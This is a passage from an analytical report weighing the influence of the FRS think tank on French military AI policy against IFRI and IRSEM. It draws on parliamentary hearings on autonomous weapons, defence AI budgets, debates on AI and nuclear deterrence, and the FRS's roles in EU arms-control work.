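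The budget had also grown. Jean-Michel Jacques, who chaired the hearing, gave a figure of more than €2 billion for military AI by 2030, compared with the €700 million planned for 2019–2025. Rondepierre put it at €1.8 billion and said that the DGA still controlled many of the programmes this money funded.

He told deputies that the ministry had relied on outside contractors for decades and now wanted to bring AI skills back in-house. This resembles the argument in the 2019 FRS study that the forces should train and update their own AI systems and keep control of their data. It is probably the closest that later policy came to moving towards the FRS's position.

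The change has simpler explanations, however. Villani and colleagues, including Rondepierre, had asked for specialist teams inside the ministries in 2018. The ministry had already said in its 2019 strategy that it must have its own experts for the most sensitive tasks. Rondepierre justified the change by citing civilian AI companies such as Mistral AI, a French developer and AMIAD partner, as evidence that an organisation needs experts who can build products.

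Rondepierre's comments on jamming raise the same difficulty. Mazzuchi and colleagues had written that army doctrine should decide in advance how much a machine may do when it loses contact with its operators. Rondepierre told deputies that a commander could give a drone clear conditions for firing before it entered an area where jamming would cut the radio link. By then, though, he could learn from the war in Ukraine, where he said jamming was almost constant.

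The ministry still buys outside studies on AI, so the FRS has had openings since 2019. But much of AMIAD's work is building software, where a think tank has less to offer than on doctrine or law. The agency is also recruiting directly from the army. Rondepierre wanted soldiers to make up a tenth of its staff by the end of 2026, on postings of two or three years, so that future commanders would know the technology first-hand.

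## The FRS compared with IFRI and IRSEM, in France and in Europe

There is little sign that French officials and deputies turn to FRS researchers on military AI before those of IFRI or IRSEM, as they probably would if the FRS had special influence over French policy on the subject. When deputies investigated lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2020, they heard the director of IRSEM and nobody from the FRS or IFRI. Deputies do call on the FRS about nuclear weapons, and in two hearings on that subject in 2026 they also asked its researchers about autonomous weapons or AI.

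### What each institute has to offer

IFRI has a long public record on military AI. Jean-Christophe Noël wrote about it for the institute in 2018. Laure de Rochegonde (2022) followed with a study in IFRI's *Focus stratégique* series, while working there on the regulation of autonomous weapons and on arms control talks. She now writes as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde and heads IFRI's centre on the geopolitics of technology. Her book on war in the age of AI came out in 2024. IFRI published a paper on European defence technology in February 2026. That September, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) warned in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* that people could soon lose control of whole areas of military operations.

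The case for IFRI is that its researchers have worked steadily on the subject for eight years and publish under their own names. Officials can read their work without commissioning anything, but so can everyone else, which makes it hard to tell where an official picked up an idea.

The FRS has a different claim to influence. The army commissioned the Army 2035 note from the foundation, which also employs several specialists in nuclear deterrence, a field with few researchers in France.

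IRSEM's advantage is that it is part of the defence ministry, so its researchers can talk to the people who write policy without a contract. This also makes its influence the hardest of the three to detect, because conversations between colleagues don't produce contract award notices.

Budgets are a poor basis for comparing the three institutes. IRSEM's small share of the ministry's strategic research money can hardly cover its salaries, which the ministry presumably pays from another budget line. General think tank rankings are no better, because they score whole institutes, often by reputation. IFRI covers all of international affairs, so its work on Africa or energy could raise its ranking even if nobody had read its work on autonomous weapons.

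### Who deputies heard on autonomous weapons

The 2020 inquiry is a more direct test, because its subject was close to military AI. Two deputies, de Ganay and Gouttefarde, ran it for the National Assembly's defence committee. Their report, *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2020), lists everyone they met in about thirty hearings over nearly seven months. One of the first was Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of IRSEM.

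Most of the others came from the state, industry or the law. The deputies heard generals, military intelligence, DGRIS, the defence innovation agency, diplomats, Dassault, the Red Cross and several lawyers and roboticists. They also heard one researcher from the Saint-Cyr military academies and took a written contribution from another. In Washington they met three people from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and a director of the research institute CNA. So the deputies did consult think tanks, but they did not choose the FRS or IFRI.

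Gouttefarde wrote the 2020 budget opinion that describes the FRS's contracts in detail, so he knew what the foundation did, and ignorance can't explain the choice. Perhaps he and de Ganay thought of the FRS as a place for nuclear strategy, or perhaps nobody there was free. The pandemic also cut the inquiry short, and they had to cancel a trip to Israel.

IRSEM's hearing shows that it had access to parliament, but the hearing's effect is hard to judge. De Ganay and Gouttefarde recall that some witnesses told them fully autonomous weapons already existed, others that they could never exist, and others that they did not exist yet but might in the medium term. The two deputies chose the third view without saying who had held it. They also backed France's existing policy of regulating such weapons instead of banning them in advance, and called it "realistic". Jeangène Vilmer may have helped to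 persuade them, but he was one of many witnesses employed by the ministry, which had published that policy the year before.

In their inquiry, De Ganay and Gouttefarde say the ministry created its Task Force in April 2019, three months after the FRS finished its note for the army. If the Task Force started only then, the note had a better chance of reaching its members than the footnotes of the 2019 AI strategy suggest.

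Six years later, the Assembly took up the subject again with a proposed resolution supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, lists six people from the French Red Cross, the two ministries concerned and the electronics company Thales, but nobody from a think tank. De Roucy-Rochegonde had published a book on the subject by then, so a strong publication record does not guarantee a hearing.

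One similarity in wording is only weak evidence that Pribetich's report drew on de Roucy-Rochegonde's work. He writes that recent technology seems to be changing the nature of war itself, which is the question in the title of her article, but the article came out three months after his report. He could have found the idea in her book, but the left-wing deputy Bastien Lachaud had already made the same claim about autonomous weapons in an annex to the 2020 inquiry.

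Pribetich also uses the three degrees of human control that appear in the FRS's note for the army, but he cites the UN's disarmament research institute for them. The FRS had taken them from the Pentagon.

The more distinctive French idea is to separate two kinds of weapon. France rejects weapons that could change their own rules of use or kill without human approval. It accepts lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set strict limits in advance and a human makes the final decision to fire. Pribetich traces this distinction to an April 2021 opinion from the defence ministry's ethics committee, not to a think tank.

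The table sets these inquiries beside the 2017 Strategic Review, where the FRS did much better.

| Measure | FRS | IFRI | IRSEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Foundation of public utility | Private institute | Part of the defence ministry |
| Members and witnesses, 2017 Strategic Review | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| People heard, Villani mission on AI, 2017–18 | None identified | 1 | 2 |
| People heard, autonomous weapons inquiry, 2019–20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
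| People heard, autonomous weapons treaty report, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps to run the EU non-proliferation consortium, 2025 | Yes | No | No |

The numbers are small, and parliament has done other work on military AI. *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), for example, is a Senate report from July. Still, the FRS's strong showing in 2017 came from a review of defence as a whole, and it was not repeated in the inquiries about AI and autonomous weapons.

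### Nuclear hearings that turned to AI

Deputies heard FRS researchers on nuclear deterrence in 2020, 2023 and 2026. These invitations show that parliament respects the foundation's nuclear work, but they are not evidence about its standing on AI. In two of the 2026 sessions, however, deputies themselves raised autonomous weapons or AI.

On 18 February 2026, the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee held a round table on rearmament and arms control (*Compte rendu n° 42, Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2026). Pribetich asked whether France would support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Benjamin Hautecouverture of the FRS replied that no autonomous *strategic* system existed, by which he in effect meant a nuclear one. He said that engineers had been discussing autonomy since the 1970s and 1980s, and told deputies to be wary of dramatic announcements, especially about China.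 He added that French and British weapons engineers had an almost visceral distrust of autonomous technology in nuclear forces.

The FRS researcher answered a question about battlefield weapons as a nuclear specialist and did not address the treaty. The answer does not seem to have reassured Pribetich. In June the European affairs committee adopted his resolution, which predicts that lethal autonomous weapons could emerge "dans un avenir très proche" (in the very near future) and compares the concerns they raise to those about the atomic bomb in the late 1940s. It also urges governments to open treaty negotiations. The researcher had direct access to the deputy who wrote the resolution, but the deputy took the opposite view.

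The second session took place on 1 April, a month after Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43, Commission de la défense nationale* (2026), the deputy Frank Giletti asked whether AI would make deterrence stronger or less stable. Emmanuelle Maitre of the FRS said that several states had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, although nobody could verify the promises. She thought few states were seriously considering giving up that control. Most research dealt with the decision to launch, but she thought AI's more immediate effects might lie in the technical and less visible ways it was changing nuclear operations.

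Maitre's argument is specific enough to look for in later policy, but finding it there would be weak evidence of FRS influence, because a researcher at IFRI had made a similar point three years earlier.

### What the FRS argued about AI and deterrence

That researcher was Héloïse Fayet, who reviewed French sources in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) for the European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on security across Europe. She named two main think tank sources: IFRI, her employer, and the bulletin of the Observatoire de la dissuasion, which the FRS publishes. She also called Hautecouverture, of the FRS, one of the most prolific writers in French on AI and nuclear deterrence. This praise is more credible than her mention of IFRI because the FRS is a rival of her employer.

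There was little competition, however. Fayet found no French books on the subject comparable to those in English, and only a few papers by think tanks or academics that dealt with it directly. She also used essays by military officers, who she thought might be better informed than the think tanks.

Hautecouverture, as Fayet quotes him, divided the subject into two questions. The first is whether AI is already upsetting the balance between nuclear powers, or soon will. The second is whether it endangers that balance or could help preserve it. He considered both open, though he noted that most writers on the subject saw more risks than opportunities.

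He then defined "strategic stability" narrowly, as the situation in which each nuclear state believes that its rivals cannot disable its deterrent. By this definition, a use of AI is destabilising if it would tempt a state to strike first or to build more and different weapons. In Fayet's example, a state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack might invest in AI to detect incoming missiles and prepare to launch its own as soon as the system raised an alarm, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

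AI could also help. Faster detection might give leaders more time to think, and automated systems could back up human ones. Fayet reports that French researchers nevertheless did not expect a machine to replace human responsibility for a launch.

In her own paper, she looks beyond that decision. An aircraft carrying a nuclear missile has to survive the same air defences as any other, so AI that helps conventional aircraft would also help a nuclear raid. Underwater drones could clear the route that French missile submarines take out of Brest. Maitre's later remarks about nuclear operations fit this reasoning, which was in print on IFRI's side of the debate by 2023.

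French officials showed little sign of taking up the FRS's questions. Fayet found that none of the official documents dealt directly with AI in nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders receive warnings and give launch orders. Most officials in the field regarded it as a non-subject. She described two attitudes that discouraged discussion. One was that AI was so dangerous that discussing it might bring on a catastrophe, and the other was that nuclear command was so sensitive that France would never allow AI into it.

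French doctrine may make the silence easier to maintain. France has no early-warning system of its own and plans to retaliate after an attack, so it has less use for software that would speed up a launch. France's official position was that AI posed no problem for the credibility of its deterrent.

Secrecy makes this silence weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. The president and his personal military staff control nuclear strategy, and even the armed forces' concept paper on AI left deterrence out. The FRS may have briefed officials privately. The defence ministry also buys research on deterrence through an observatory contract, so FRS analyses could well have reached the relevant officials. But Fayet thought Hautecouverture's analysis reflected the general French attitude, and Hautecouverture's 2026 remark about distrustful engineers described a view the state already held, so neither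 is a case of the FRS changing anyone's mind.

According to the European Leadership Network's summary of Fayet's paper (2023), she recommended that France build expertise through scholarships, a university chair or a seminar, increase contact between computer scientists and nuclear specialists, and pursue a joint initiative on AI by the five recognised nuclear powers. If France adopts any of these proposals, IFRI will have a better claim to the credit than the FRS.

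### The FRS's work for the European Union

Unlike IFRI and IRSEM, the FRS is one of the six institutes that run the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, which gives EU officials research and advice on arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute coordinates the consortium, and a wider network of 116 institutes and university departments supports it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/889* (2025) gives the consortium €4.5 million for its 2025 to 2028 phase.

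The FRS leads two parts of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's work. It runs the website and outreach, and it organises an annual consultative meeting between researchers, national officials and EU staff. It has done this for some time, and the consortium credits it with organising the June 2023 meeting. Under the new decision, the meeting has one session on non-proliferation and another on arms exports, each with up to fifty people, and produces reports and recommendations for the EU's foreign policy chief.

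This gives the FRS good access, since it prepares the agenda with the EU's diplomatic service and can bring researchers together with the officials who handle these issues. But member states and the diplomatic service also propose topics for the consortium to study, much as the French ministry does with its own contracts. One stated purpose of the meeting is for officials to suggest research topics to the think tanks.

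The decision mentions AI by name only as a tool for translating an online course and reading it aloud, a task assigned to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. "Emerging technologies" are among the topics for the annual meeting, so the FRS could put military AI on the agenda, but the decision does not require it to and cites no FRS research on the subject.

The FRS's other EU role is further from AI. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2025) makes it solely responsible for a three-year project, worth about €1.1 million, to promote the Hague Code, a set of transparency measures for ballistic missiles. *EU Council Decision 2025/2598 in support of the HCoC* (2025), a statement on the website of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, says that the FRS also carried out earlier projects of this kind, and lists EU decisions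 going back to 2008. The EU clearly trusts the foundation, but the FRS's job is to win support for a code that the EU already backs, under the supervision of the EU's foreign policy chief, and the decision's articles do not mention AI.

There may be little European policy on the military use of AI for a think tank to shape. Pribetich's original resolution invited EU institutions to write a doctrine on autonomy in weapons. Constance Le Grip and six other deputies objected that such a doctrine was a matter for each state. They withdrew their amendment, but the committee replaced the invitation with a request that France clarify its own position.
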